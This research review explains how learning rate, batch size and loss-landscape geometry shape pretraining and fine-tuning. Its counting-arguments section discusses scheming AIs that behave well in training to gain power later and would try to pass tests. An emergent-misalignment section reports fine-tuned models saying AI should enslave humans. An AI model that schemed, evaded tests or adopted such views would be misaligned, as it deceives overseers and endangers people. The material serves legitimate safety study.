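*How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the earlier work on rising sharpness. Zhou and colleagues trained models of 93 million and 170 million weights with the LLaMA-2 architecture and found that the sharpness began high and then fell steeply. This would explain why developers use warmup, in which the learning rate starts near zero and climbs to its peak. When Zhou and colleagues shortened the warmup to 16 steps, the loss spiked and then stalled. Higher peak rates needed proportionally longer warmups, except at the highest rate they tried, where the best length stopped growing.

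The two findings conflict less than they appear to. Sharpness in these language models was extremely low at random initialisation and jumped after the first update, but Zhou and colleagues leave this one-step rise out of their curves. They also plot the ordinary Hessian while training with a version of Adam, for which the edge of stability depends on the rescaled Hessian. With a simplified version of RMSProp, Cohen and colleagues saw the ordinary eigenvalues move freely while the rescaled sharpness stayed at its threshold. A fall in ordinary sharpness is therefore compatible with training at the edge of stability.

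Later in pretraining, the batch size mattered more. Zhou and colleagues ran the 170-million-weight model for 20,480 steps with batches of between 0.49 million and 7.8 million tokens. Large batches ended at a lower loss in a narrower basin, and small batches at a higher loss in a wider one. (They measured width along a random direction, so it reflects average curvature rather than the steepest.) Their explanation is that small batches give noisier gradients. In their model of the process, training favours basins with a low value of

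loss + (noise/2) × log det H

where the noise is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, and log det H, the sum of the logarithms of the Hessian's eigenvalues, is smaller in wide basins. With little noise the loss decides, and with more noise the width counts too.

This formula predicts that dividing the learning rate by 16 should have the same effect as multiplying the batch size by 16. In the experiment, these two changes gave nearly identical loss curves, and so did dividing the rate by 4 while multiplying the batch size by 4. Dividing the rate by 4 without changing the batch size gave a curve that didn't match. The theory behind the formula assumes infinitely small steps and positive curvature in every direction, which real pretraining doesn't satisfy, so the experiment is better evidence that the ratio of learning rate to batch size matters than that the formula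 is correct.

### The river and the valley walls

Some developers keep the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and then lower it quickly at the end. The loss stays relatively high for most of such a run and then drops sharply, often to a lower value than a gradual schedule reaches. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li et al., 2024) conjectures that the loss landscape is shaped like a steep-sided valley with a river running gently downhill along its floor. In this picture, the loss is the height of the river plus the height of the weights above it. A high learning rate moves the weights downstream quickly, but noise keeps pushing them up the valley walls.

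A two-variable example shows how much progress bouncing across the valley can hide. The river has a slope of 0.1, the walls have a curvature of 10, and the gradient noise across the valley has a standard deviation of 10. At a learning rate of 0.01, bouncing adds about 0.26 to the loss on average, while movement along the river lowers the loss by 0.0001 per step. At a learning rate of 0.001, bouncing adds only about 0.025, but the loss along the river falls ten times more slowly.

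After 1,000 steps the low rate looks better, with a loss 0.015 above the starting point, against 0.16 above for the high rate. After 10,000 steps the high rate is well ahead, with a loss 0.74 below the start, against 0.075 below for the low rate. If we then lower the high rate to 0.001, the bouncing dies down within about 300 steps and the loss falls by another 0.24. Only 0.003 of that drop comes from further movement along the river. The rest is progress the run had already made but the bouncing had hidden.

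Wen and colleagues tested the river-valley picture on language models by measuring the loss along straight lines between saved versions of a model. Between two versions from the constant phase, the loss dipped and rose again, as it would between opposite walls. Between two from the final phase, it fell smoothly. They suggest that predictable tokens, such as those in factual statements, form the river, and that tokens with many plausible alternatives form the walls. A toy model that learns which word follows which reproduces most of the loss curves. Their proofs assume a single flattest direction at every point, with a clear gap in curvature between it and the next flattest, though the late drop in loss doesn't depend on this. The assumption is hard to reconcile with a Hessian that has an enormous number of eigenvalues near zero, so the river is better understood as a simplification of many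 flat directions.

### Does learning happen in the steep directions?

Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) found in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* that soon after training begins, nearly all of the gradient lies in a few directions. These are the directions in which the loss curves most sharply, the top eigenvectors of the Hessian. There are about as many of them as there are classes in the data, and they span a subspace that changes slowly. To a first approximation, a small step lowers the loss by the learning rate times the squared length of the gradient. If almost all of that length lies in, say, ten directions, almost all of the improvement should come from them. Gur-Ari and colleagues suggested that learning may take place in this tiny subspace, which would help explain how gradient descent works in so many dimensions.

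Song, Ahn and Yun (2024), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, tested this by changing the updates. They trained small networks normally until the gradient lined up with the steep directions. When they then kept only the part of each update that lay in those directions, the training loss stopped falling. When they instead removed that part, training went on as well as before, although this discarded most of every update. The image network had only reached 53% accuracy when they began changing the updates, so it still had plenty to learn.

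They again explain this with a valley. If the loss is ½(1000x² + y²), then at the point x = 0.01, y = 0.5 the slope is 10 in the x direction and 0.5 in the y direction, so the gradient points almost entirely across the valley. But x contributes only 0.05 to the loss, while y contributes 0.125. A step across the valley lowers the loss, as Gur-Ari and colleagues argue, but the noise in the next batch pushes the weights back up the wall, whereas the tiny gains along y accumulate.

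If noise causes the gradient to align with the steep directions, removing the noise should end the alignment. When Song and colleagues switched to full-batch gradient descent at a low learning rate, the alignment vanished almost at once, and it returned when they switched back. At high learning rates, the alignment appeared even without noise because of the swings at the edge of stability, and the steep part of the updates again contributed nothing lasting. Adam behaved the same way. In one comparison, Adam without momentum took longer steps relative to the gradient than plain gradient descent did, about 47 times as long in the flat directions but only about three times as long in the steep ones. This may partly explain why Adam trains faster.

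Other groups have reproduced the main result. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) finds it when several machines train copies of a model and periodically average them. In *BSFA* (2025), rescaling the steep part of the updates hardly changed training speed, while rescaling the flat part changed it markedly. However, *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) reports that training without the steep directions from the start often diverges at larger learning rates. The steep part seems necessary to keep the weights near the valley floor, at least early on. *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (2026) works out which step sizes allow each part to lower the loss, so whether a part helps can also depend on the learning rate.

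Later work therefore supports Gur-Ari and colleagues' measurement but contradicts their inference from it. Training can still succeed in a small subspace chosen in a different way. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) picks directions according to how a whole training run responds to changes in its starting weights, and training in about 750 to 1,000 of them did little harm to the final test loss. Fine-tuning can also succeed in few dimensions, but those aren't the Hessian's steepest directions either.

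The gradient describes the loss accurately only over a very small step, so it is a poor guide to where training will be after ten thousand steps. Two runs that start from the same weights and use the same data can follow different paths because one takes longer steps or uses smaller batches. A run with longer steps can't stay in the sharpest regions, while smaller batches make the gradient noisier, and a noisier run tends towards wider basins. A prediction about where training will end up, or a claim that it can't reach some region, therefore has to specify the learning rate and batch size as well as the landscape.

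## Which of many possible solutions does training find?

An enormous number of solutions fit the training data equally well, and the learning rate and batch size affect which one training finds. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) count these solutions for a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of functions that get all 992 examples right has about 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions fail on the other problems, yet trained networks learn to solve problems they haven't seen.

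Networks can also learn bad solutions, which fit the training data but fail on new data. Tom Goldstein and colleagues, whose work Belrose and Pope cite, "poisoned" image classifiers by rewarding them during training for doing badly on a separate set of images. The poisoned networks fit the training images almost perfectly but scored below 53% on test images, where random guessing scores 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5%, although many of the bad solutions were close by in weight space. Since both kinds of solution have a low training loss, something other than the loss must favour the good ones.

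### The volume hypothesis

Training may favour solutions that occupy larger regions of weight space. According to the volume hypothesis, solutions that generalise (work on new examples) fill far more of that space than solutions that don't, so training tends to find them.

In high dimensions, it is very hard to guess which of two regions is larger. If two regions in 10,000 dimensions have the same shape, but one is 1% wider in every direction, the wider one has 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, times the volume of the other. A 1% difference in width would be too small to notice on a plot. If the wider region were instead ten times narrower than the other in 40 directions, and still 1% wider in the rest, it would look much sharper to anyone who measured only the steepest directions, but it would still have about 1,100 times the volume.

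In the strongest version of the hypothesis, training works like Bayesian sampling, so the probability of ending at a particular weight setting is proportional to its probability at initialisation multiplied by e^(−loss). Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, think this is probably false for real networks. Gradient descent approaches a valley floor much faster along steep directions than along gentle ones, so it doesn't spread its end points over the valley as Bayesian sampling would. They find a weaker version more plausible, in which volume determines how often training ends in each basin, but not where in the basin it stops.

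### Finding networks by guessing

One test of the volume hypothesis replaces gradient descent with guess and check, which draws random weights until a set fits the training data. The chance of getting a particular kind of solution is then exactly its share of the volume, measured under the distribution the weights are drawn from. If these networks generalise as well as trained ones, gradient descent speeds up the search without biasing it towards particular kinds of solution.

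The number of random guesses needed to fit a training set grows quickly with its size. A network that labelled images at random as one of two classes would fit 16 training images once in 65,536 tries, and 32 images once in 4.3 billion. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) avoided this guessing by using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that exactly matches infinitely wide random networks. They trained a million networks to tell even from odd handwritten digits, using 10,000 training images, and recorded how each network labelled 100 test images. They then drew a million labellings from the Gaussian process, conditioned on the same training data.

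There are about 10³⁰ ways to label 100 images, and only about 1 in 10²⁵ makes three mistakes or fewer. Yet trained networks mislabelled an average of 1.88% of the test images, and the random sampler 1.61%. The two methods found 913 labellings in common, which accounted for 97.70% of the training runs and 99.96% of the random samples. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the architecture is the main reason networks generalise and that the optimiser makes a smaller difference. The evidence is strong for very wide networks on an easy task, but the infinite-width approximation could hide effects that matter in narrower networks.

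Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, tested several optimisers that don't use gradients, including guess and check, on networks of finite width. With few training examples, these methods matched the test accuracy of stochastic gradient descent. Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, argue that this result comes from how an architecture turns weights into functions. They could reproduce the result with a different loss function, but not with an architecture they had designed to have no preference for simple functions.

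Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a problem with the comparison. Chiang and colleagues had drawn each starting weight uniformly between −1 and 1, a much wider range than usual. Large weights produce large outputs, so as soon as a network classifies every training image correctly, its loss is almost zero and the gradient nearly vanishes. Training therefore stops soon afterwards, leaving some images only just on the correct side of the decision boundary. Guess and check doesn't have this problem, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network leaves its classifications unchanged.

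Peleg and Hein produced 2,000 networks with each method, using 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With Chiang's starting weights, gradient descent averaged 83.6% on test images and guess and check averaged 82.8%. With standard starting weights, gradient descent's average rose to 96.3%, while guess and check's hardly changed. Running gradient descent on networks that guess and check had found nearly always improved them, even though they already fitted the training data perfectly. So most of the weight settings that fit these 16 images generalise far better than chance, but gradient descent finds a small subset that generalises better still.

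Peleg and Hein then varied the size of the networks. Widening them helped gradient descent but left guess and check about the same, so the benefit of width came from the optimiser. Adding layers made guess and check worse and made gradient descent worse or no better, so they attribute the effect of depth to the architecture. They don't claim that depth is harmful in general, since deep networks do well on datasets too large for guess and check.

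Two sets of theorems show how much the answer depends on the architecture. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied matrix factorisation, where a product of weight matrices has to reconstruct a simple matrix from too few measurements. They proved that guess and check gets worse as the matrices get wider, until it does no better than ignoring the data, while earlier work had proved that gradient descent can succeed. The width result holds with no activation and with activations such as tanh, where flipping the input's sign flips the output's sign. With no activation and suitably normalised weights, adding layers improves guess and check until it eventually becomes perfect.

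*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proved a more favourable result for ReLU networks. Suppose a network 10 units wide could fit the data, and we draw random weights for one 1,000 units wide and 10 layers deep. The small network can sit inside the large one. Only the weights leading into the small network's units need particular values, and there are about 10 × 1,000 of these in each layer, or 100,000 in total. The other 9.9 million or so lead into spare units that the small network doesn't use, so they can take any values in their range, which leaves an enormous volume of good solutions.

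Madhow and Wang bound the error of a random network that fits the training data, assuming that some small network explains the data. Their bound is roughly the number of constrained weights times the small network's depth, divided by the number of examples. Depth matters because small errors in the weights can grow from layer to layer. The bound explains why guessing can work in an oversized network. But it gets worse as the large network gets wider, so it doesn't explain why widening a network helps gradient descent.

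### Measuring the volume around a trained network

Guess and check isn't feasible for networks of a practical size, so Scherlis and Belrose start from a trained network and estimate the size of the region around it in which its behaviour stays nearly the same. They measure the change in behaviour with KL divergence, which is zero when two models predict the same probabilities and grows as their predictions move apart. They move in a straight line from the trained weights until the divergence passes a threshold, and repeat this in many directions.

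Sampling directions at random gives badly wrong estimates of volume. Take an ellipsoid in 10,000 dimensions that extends 1 unit from its centre along half of its axes and 10 units along the other half. Its volume is 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ times that of a ball of radius 1. But in nearly every random direction, its surface is only about 1.4 units from the centre. The typical estimate of the ratio would therefore be that distance to the power of 10,000, or roughly 10¹⁴⁸⁴, which is too small by a factor of more than 10³⁵⁰⁰. A few directions would correct the average, but they are too rare to find by chance. Scherlis and Belrose therefore sample flat directions more often, using the running record of squared gradients that the Adam optimiser already keeps, and then correct for the uneven sampling.

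For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, the estimated probability that a random initialisation would land in the trained model's region is 1 in 10^360,000,000. In a comparison of a normal and a poisoned image classifier with 3.4 million weights each, the poisoned one ended in a smaller region, as the volume hypothesis predicts. Its region had been the larger one for much of training, and became the smaller one at around 30,000 steps, when its performance on held-out images also fell well behind. The method tends to underestimate volumes, and it isn't clear by how much. The comparison between the two classifiers is more reliable than the absolute figures because it came out the same way with and without the correction for flat directions.

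Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics associated with Sumio Watanabe, offers another measure. Suppose we take the region around a minimum where the loss is at most c above its lowest value, then make c smaller. The volume V shrinks roughly as

V(c) ∝ c^λ

and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. If the loss is w², the region is 2√c wide, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the region is 2c^(1/4) wide and λ is 1/4. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. The Hessian can't tell w⁴ from a weight with no effect, because the curvature at the minimum is zero in both cases, but the learning coefficient can. This matters for networks, whose Hessians have so many eigenvalues near zero.

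With n weights and positive curvature in every direction, λ is n/2. In networks it is lower, and researchers use it to measure a solution's complexity, with lower values indicating simpler solutions. However, λ measures how fast the volume shrinks, not how large it is. If both regions in the 10,000-dimensional example have quadratic walls, λ is 5,000 for both, even though one is 10⁴³ times larger.

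### Counting arguments about deceptive AI

Some arguments about the risks of AI also depend on which solutions are more common. *Counting arguments in AI safety* states their general form: if we draw from a space that contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. In his report *Scheming AIs* (2023), the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith applies this reasoning to "schemers", AI systems that behave well in training so that they can gain power and pursue other goals later.

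The counting argument is that a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, since good behaviour in training would help with nearly all of them, while a model that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to score as well. More of the possible high-scoring models are therefore schemers than non-schemers, so training should produce a schemer, other things being equal. Carlsmith relies more on a looser version, which he calls the "hazy" counting argument. In this version, there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it.

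Belrose and Pope reject the inference that training is more likely to find a kind of solution because it is more numerous. They point out that, by the same reasoning, networks should memorise their training data and fail on everything else, since the functions that do this vastly outnumber the ones that generalise. The addition example shows that this prediction is badly wrong. They think the mistake lies in the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to prefer one. The probabilities it assigns depend on how we divide up the possibilities. For example, the chance of rolling a six is one in six if we count the faces of the die, but one in two if we count only "six" and "not six".

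They also doubt that goals are the right things to count. The argument assumes that a model has a slot for a goal and separate machinery for pursuing whatever goal is there. On their view, a network learns many context-dependent habits of behaviour, and "goal" is a label that people apply to the result. If so, we would learn nothing about what training produces by counting possible goals.

Some people who replied to the essay conceded that the strict argument is weak, because training doesn't pick goals uniformly at random, and kept the hazy version only as weak evidence. Others rejected the comparison with memorisation. They argued that networks avoid memorising today partly because researchers spent years finding methods that work, and that nobody has done the same for scheming.

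The guess-and-check experiments support Belrose and Pope's objection to counting functions. If counting were the right method, a network that fits 16 images should do no better than chance on new ones, but networks sampled in proportion to volume scored 82.8%. This objection doesn't apply to arguments that compare volumes. But an argument from volume would need evidence that schemers fill more of weight space than non-schemers. None of these experiments measures that, and we can't infer it from the number of goals a schemer could have.

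Developers can catch a model that has memorised its training data by testing it on new examples, but a scheming model would try to pass such tests. The fact that networks generalise well is therefore only limited evidence against scheming.

### Why a narrow lesson becomes a broad one

Fine-tuning lets researchers compare two solutions directly. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also gave harmful answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, for example by saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no harmful answers to these questions. The rate was about 50% for the more capable GPT-4.1.

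Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. It didn't appear when they trained models on secure code, or when the user in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, such as for teaching. So the insecure code alone was not enough to cause it.

When a model is fine-tuned on examples of bad behaviour in one task, at least two solutions fit the data. The model can learn to behave badly only on that task or in general. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, asked why fine-tuning finds the general solution. They trained a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions. Mixing in good advice on other subjects didn't separate the two behaviours. With enough added to eliminate general misalignment,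 the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't find the narrow solution, but training does find it when the loss includes a penalty on the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' answers to non-medical questions. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general questions.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues compared the two solutions in three ways, both for a single vector added to one layer's activations and for two sizes of LoRA. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the model's weights and learns a small matrix to add to them.

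- **Loss for a given size of change.** They scaled each learned change up and down and measured the loss on the medical training data. The general solution reached a lower loss, and usually with a smaller change.
- **Stability under noise.** They replaced the learned change x with √(1 − ε²)·x + ε·y, where y is random and perpendicular to x, so that the change turned away from its learned direction. The loss rose faster for the narrow solution at every noise level.
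- **Further training.** When they removed the penalty and carried on training from the narrow solution, the model moved to the general one.

The noise result is what we would expect if the general solution filled more volume, but the loss was measured only around a small set of added parameters. Volume may not be needed to explain the outcome, because the general solution also has a lower training loss. That is enough to lead gradient descent to it if a downhill path exists, and the experiment without the penalty suggests that one does.

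Surprisingly, a model that behaves badly everywhere is better at giving bad medical advice than one that behaves badly only on medical questions. A possible explanation, raised in the discussion of these results, is that the narrow model first has to recognise that a question is medical. The loss on an answer is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. Suppose there are 50 medical questions, and the general model gives each bad answer a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.105 each. The narrow model does the same on 49 of them but doesn't recognise the last as medical, and gives its bad answer a probability of 0.01. The loss on that answer is 4.6, which nearly doubles the average. This is still a hypothesis, and it doesn't explain why bad medical advice and praise for dictators are so closely connected in the model.

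Changing the path of training doesn't easily lead to the narrow solution either. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice with 29 learning-rate schedules, some of which repeatedly raised the rate to push training towards other minima. None of the schedules produced a model that was clearly less misaligned at a similar or lower training loss. This agrees with Turner and Soligo's results, although it covers only one model and one dataset.

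The general solution may not be fully general. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai et al., 2026) measured how far each test question was from the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations, across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Fine-tuned models tended to give less harmful answers to more distant questions, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. The paper averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions, so predictions for a single question would be less accurate. Switching the format of the data between advice and code while keeping the content the same also cut misalignment by about half on average.

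Fine-tuning one model on bad medical advice and on bad financial advice shifted its activations in similar directions, with a cosine of 0.77, but the directions for bad medical advice and insecure code were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned. Training on insecure code and training on bad advice therefore seem to lead to different solutions, even though both models give harmful answers to questions outside their training data.

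## How close to a pretrained model is a good fine-tune?

Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples can change the behaviour of a model with billions of weights, as it did with insecure code and bad medical advice. This suggests good solutions are in some sense close to the pretrained weights. Researchers have measured closeness by counting how many numbers fine-tuning has to adjust, and by checking how often a random change to the weights improves the model.

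### Training in a random subspace

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, asked how many adjustable numbers a network needs. They froze the network's starting weights, drew k random directions in weight space, and let training move only along those:

weights = starting weights + z₁ × direction 1 + … + zₖ × direction k

Gradient descent adjusts the k numbers z, which all start at zero. Li and colleagues repeated the training with increasing k until the network reached 90% of the performance of ordinary training. The smallest k that does so is the intrinsic dimension. For a network with 199,210 weights that classifies handwritten digits, it was about 750.

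A toy problem in the same paper shows why so few directions can be enough. It has 1,000 variables in ten groups of 100. The first group must sum to 1, the second to 2, and so on up to 10. These ten equations leave a 990-dimensional set of solutions, and random subspaces first contained a solution when they had ten dimensions.

Suppose m linear equations define the solutions. A point in the subspace has k coordinates, so substituting it into the equations gives m equations in k unknowns. If the subspace's directions are random, these equations almost certainly have a solution once k is at least m. In three dimensions, for example, two equations define a line of solutions. A random line through the starting point will almost certainly miss the solution line, but a random plane through that point will almost certainly cross it.

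This condition doesn't depend on the total number of variables. In line with this, when Li and colleagues trained 20 networks to classify digits, the networks' sizes differed by a factor of 24 but their intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33. The extra weights mostly enlarged the set of solutions. By contrast, memorising random labels for 50,000 digit images took 190,000 dimensions, or 3.8 per image, because each arbitrary label is roughly a separate constraint.

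The solutions of a real network form a curved set, which a flat subspace can miss even when it has enough dimensions, as a plane can miss a sphere. A low intrinsic dimension also doesn't mean solutions are nearby. With n variables and m linear constraints, the closest solution in a random k-dimensional subspace is typically about √(n/(k − m)) times as far away as the closest solution overall. For a billion variables, 200 constraints and 1,000 random directions, that is about 1,100 times as far. Searching in a subspace can also be slower. In *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026), networks that solve physical equations reached their usual loss in only ten random dimensions, but took longer.

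Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, ran the same experiment from pretrained weights instead of random ones. RoBERTa-Large, a language model with about 355 million weights, needed 207 dimensions to learn whether two sentences are paraphrases, and 774 for a similar task with questions. (The 90% threshold is generous, since a model that normally scores 85% has to reach only 76.5%.)

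They also pretrained a smaller RoBERTa from scratch and measured its intrinsic dimension on six tasks every 10,000 updates. The dimension fell steadily, although pretraining never used those tasks. Larger models also tended to have lower intrinsic dimensions. Pretraining therefore seems to teach a model most of what it needs for a task, leaving fewer constraints for fine-tuning to satisfy.

### From LoRA to 13 numbers

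LoRA also trains few numbers, but it doesn't restrict them to random directions. The change it adds to a layer's frozen weight matrix W is the product of two thin matrices:

new W = W + AB

If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million entries. At rank 8, A is 4,096 by 8 and B is 8 by 4,096, so together they have 65,536 entries, or 0.4% as many. B reduces the layer's input to eight numbers, and A turns those into a change in the layer's output. Training adjusts both matrices, so it can find useful directions. *Tina* (2025) trains small reasoning models this way at rank 32.

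Even at rank 1, LoRA trains about three million numbers in an 8-billion-weight Llama model. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much lower with a method called TinyLoRA:

new W = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V describe the two strongest directions of the original matrix, and each P is a fixed random 2 × 2 matrix that recombines them. Training adjusts only the numbers v, and many layers can share them, so a fine-tune can have as few as one trained number.

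Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. Training 13 parameters (26 bytes) raised its accuracy from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. Supervised training on worked solutions reached only 83% and 84% with the same numbers of parameters. They argue that to imitate a worked solution, a model has to learn a lot of irrelevant wording, whereas a reward carries only one bit, which is whether the answer is right.

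Thirteen numbers can't contain much mathematics. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge and that training mainly changes its style, for example by making its answers longer. With a different evaluation set-up in the same paper, the model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before fine-tuning, and training the 13 numbers added only 3.6 points. Part of the original 15-point gain may therefore come from adapting to the prompt or the answer format.

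The gains on harder problems are more convincing. Over six mathematics benchmarks, training 13 numbers raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%, while training all 7.6 billion weights instead raised it to 55.2%. Larger models needed fewer numbers to get close to their full performance. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many as Qwen models, possibly because Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining. These results are all for mathematics, so they may not carry over to other subjects.

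### Fine-tuning without gradients

If solutions are plentiful enough, a search may not need the gradient at all. Zeroth-order methods use only the model's scores. One family of them, evolution strategies, repeats the following steps:

1. Make N copies of the model and add different random noise to all the weights of each.
2. Score every copy on the task.
3. Standardise the scores, by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation.
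4. Average the noise vectors, weighted by the standardised scores, and move the original model a short way along the result.

Earlier work on evolution strategies used 10,000 or more copies for models with at most a few million weights. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used 30 copies for models with up to 8 billion. Its main test was Countdown, in which the model must combine a few given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, such as 950 = 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Evolution strategies raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from 10.0% to 60.5%, while the best reinforcement-learning run reached 32.5%. They also beat reinforcement learning on the six other models tested, even though Qiu and colleagues tuned the reinforcement-learning settings for each model and kept those of evolution strategies fixed.

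This is surprising, because 30 random directions contain almost none of the gradient of a function with billions of variables. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) calculate that, when the score changes linearly, a step that moves a distance α along the gradient also moves about α√(n/N) sideways, where n is the number of weights and N is the number of copies. With 7 billion weights and 30 copies, the sideways movement is about 15,000 times as large as the movement along the gradient. The method can only work if moving sideways does little harm, so the landscape has to be nearly flat in most directions. Chen and colleagues' random walks and the near-zero bulk of Hessian eigenvalues both suggest that it is.

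Dailey and colleagues also found that partway through training, all 30 copies usually scored worse than the model they came from, yet that model kept improving. All the noise vectors have nearly the same length, so curvature lowers every copy's score by about the same amount, and the differences between the scores still reflect the slope.

Suppose the slope typically raises or lowers a copy's score by 1 point, while curvature lowers every copy's score by 5 points. The luckiest of 30 copies gains about 2 points from the slope, so it ends up 3 points below the original. With the settings Dailey and colleagues used, the averaged step goes half as far uphill as a typical copy and so gains 0.5 points. Most of the sideways noise cancels, and the whole step is about 11 times shorter than a copy's displacement. The drop from curvature grows with the square of the distance, so it shrinks by a factor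 of 120, to 0.04 points, and the model improves by 0.46 points even though every copy got worse.

When Dailey and colleagues made the noise smaller, more copies beat the original, but training made much less progress because random variation in the scores obscured the slope. Moving towards only the best of the 30 copies worked, but not as well as averaging. So the quality of individual copies is a poor guide to whether the search is succeeding.

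Evaluating so many altered models takes a lot of compute. A variant called EGGROLL makes the noise in each weight matrix low-rank, as in LoRA. According to *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026), this lets very large populations run at close to the speed of ordinary text generation, and for wide matrices, sampling with even rank-1 noise is almost as efficient as sampling with full-rank noise.

### Fine-tuning by guessing

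Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, removed the repeated steps as well and simply guessed. They define solution density as the probability that random noise improves a model's score by at least a margin m:

δ(m) = P[score(θ + ε) ≥ score(θ) + m]

Here θ is the pretrained weights and ε is Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.001 per weight in their measurements.

Gan and Isola tried 500 random changes on Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 32 billion weights. The share that at least matched the original model rose with model size, from 0% to 64% on GSM8K and from 8% to 60% on Countdown. The share that beat the original by a larger margin, such as five points, also rose. On a smooth slope, about half of all sufficiently small random steps improve the score, so a share of 60% is surprising mainly because the changes were so large. Noise of this size moves a 7-billion-weight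 model a distance of about 84. The changes that helped most on one task tended to hurt on others, which led Gan and Isola to describe large models as surrounded by a "thicket" of specialists.

Gan and Isola's fine-tuning method, RandOpt, draws 5,000 random changes, scores each on 200 training examples, and keeps the best 50. The 50 resulting models then vote on every new question. Gan and Isola compared RandOpt with evolution strategies and with PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement-learning methods, giving each method the same training compute. The results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct include a task where the model classifies chemical reactions.

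| Method | Answers per question | Countdown | GSM8K | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1 | 10.0% | 79.8% | 38.5% |
| PPO | 1 | 35.3% | 83.1% | 44.7% |
| GRPO | 1 | 32.6% | 83.2% | 49.7% |
| Evolution strategies | 1 | 55.6% | 85.8% | 52.9% |
| RandOpt | 50 | 58.4% | 87.1% | 42.3% |
| Evolution strategies with voting | 50 | 61.9% | 87.9% | 39.8% |

RandOpt matched or beat reinforcement learning in most of Gan and Isola's comparisons, but it had the advantage of a vote. Across six models and seven tasks, evolution strategies with a vote beat RandOpt 26 times, lost 15 times and tied once. Reinforcement learning may also have had poor settings in some runs. On Countdown, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 10.0% with GRPO in Gan and Isola's experiments, but 51.3% when Qiu and colleagues tuned GRPO's settings.

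Comparing methods at equal training compute also leaves out the compute needed to use the result. *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (2026) explains that the search needs one answer per guess per example, which is a million answers here, and then 50 answers for every new question. A single best guess performs substantially worse than the vote. Gan and Isola recovered most of the benefit by training one model on the 50 models' answers, which took about 2% of the compute used for the search. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K, this model scored 84.3%, compared with 87.1% for the vote.

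Some of the improvement was in formatting. Gan and Isola analysed the GSM8K results using a checker that rejected answers in the wrong format. Of the points gained, 19.0 came from questions the original model had solved but formatted wrongly, and 12.3 from questions it had got wrong. Much of GRPO's gain was also in formatting.

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains but doubt that nearby specialists explain them. They left the weights unchanged and added noise to the scores from which the model picks its next token, giving each variant a fixed random preference for some tokens over others. They then selected and voted as before. On a set of competition mathematics problems, this raised OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's score from 63.3% to 81.3%, while noise in the weights reached 74.7% with the same number of guesses. With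 5,000 guesses each, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 comparisons.

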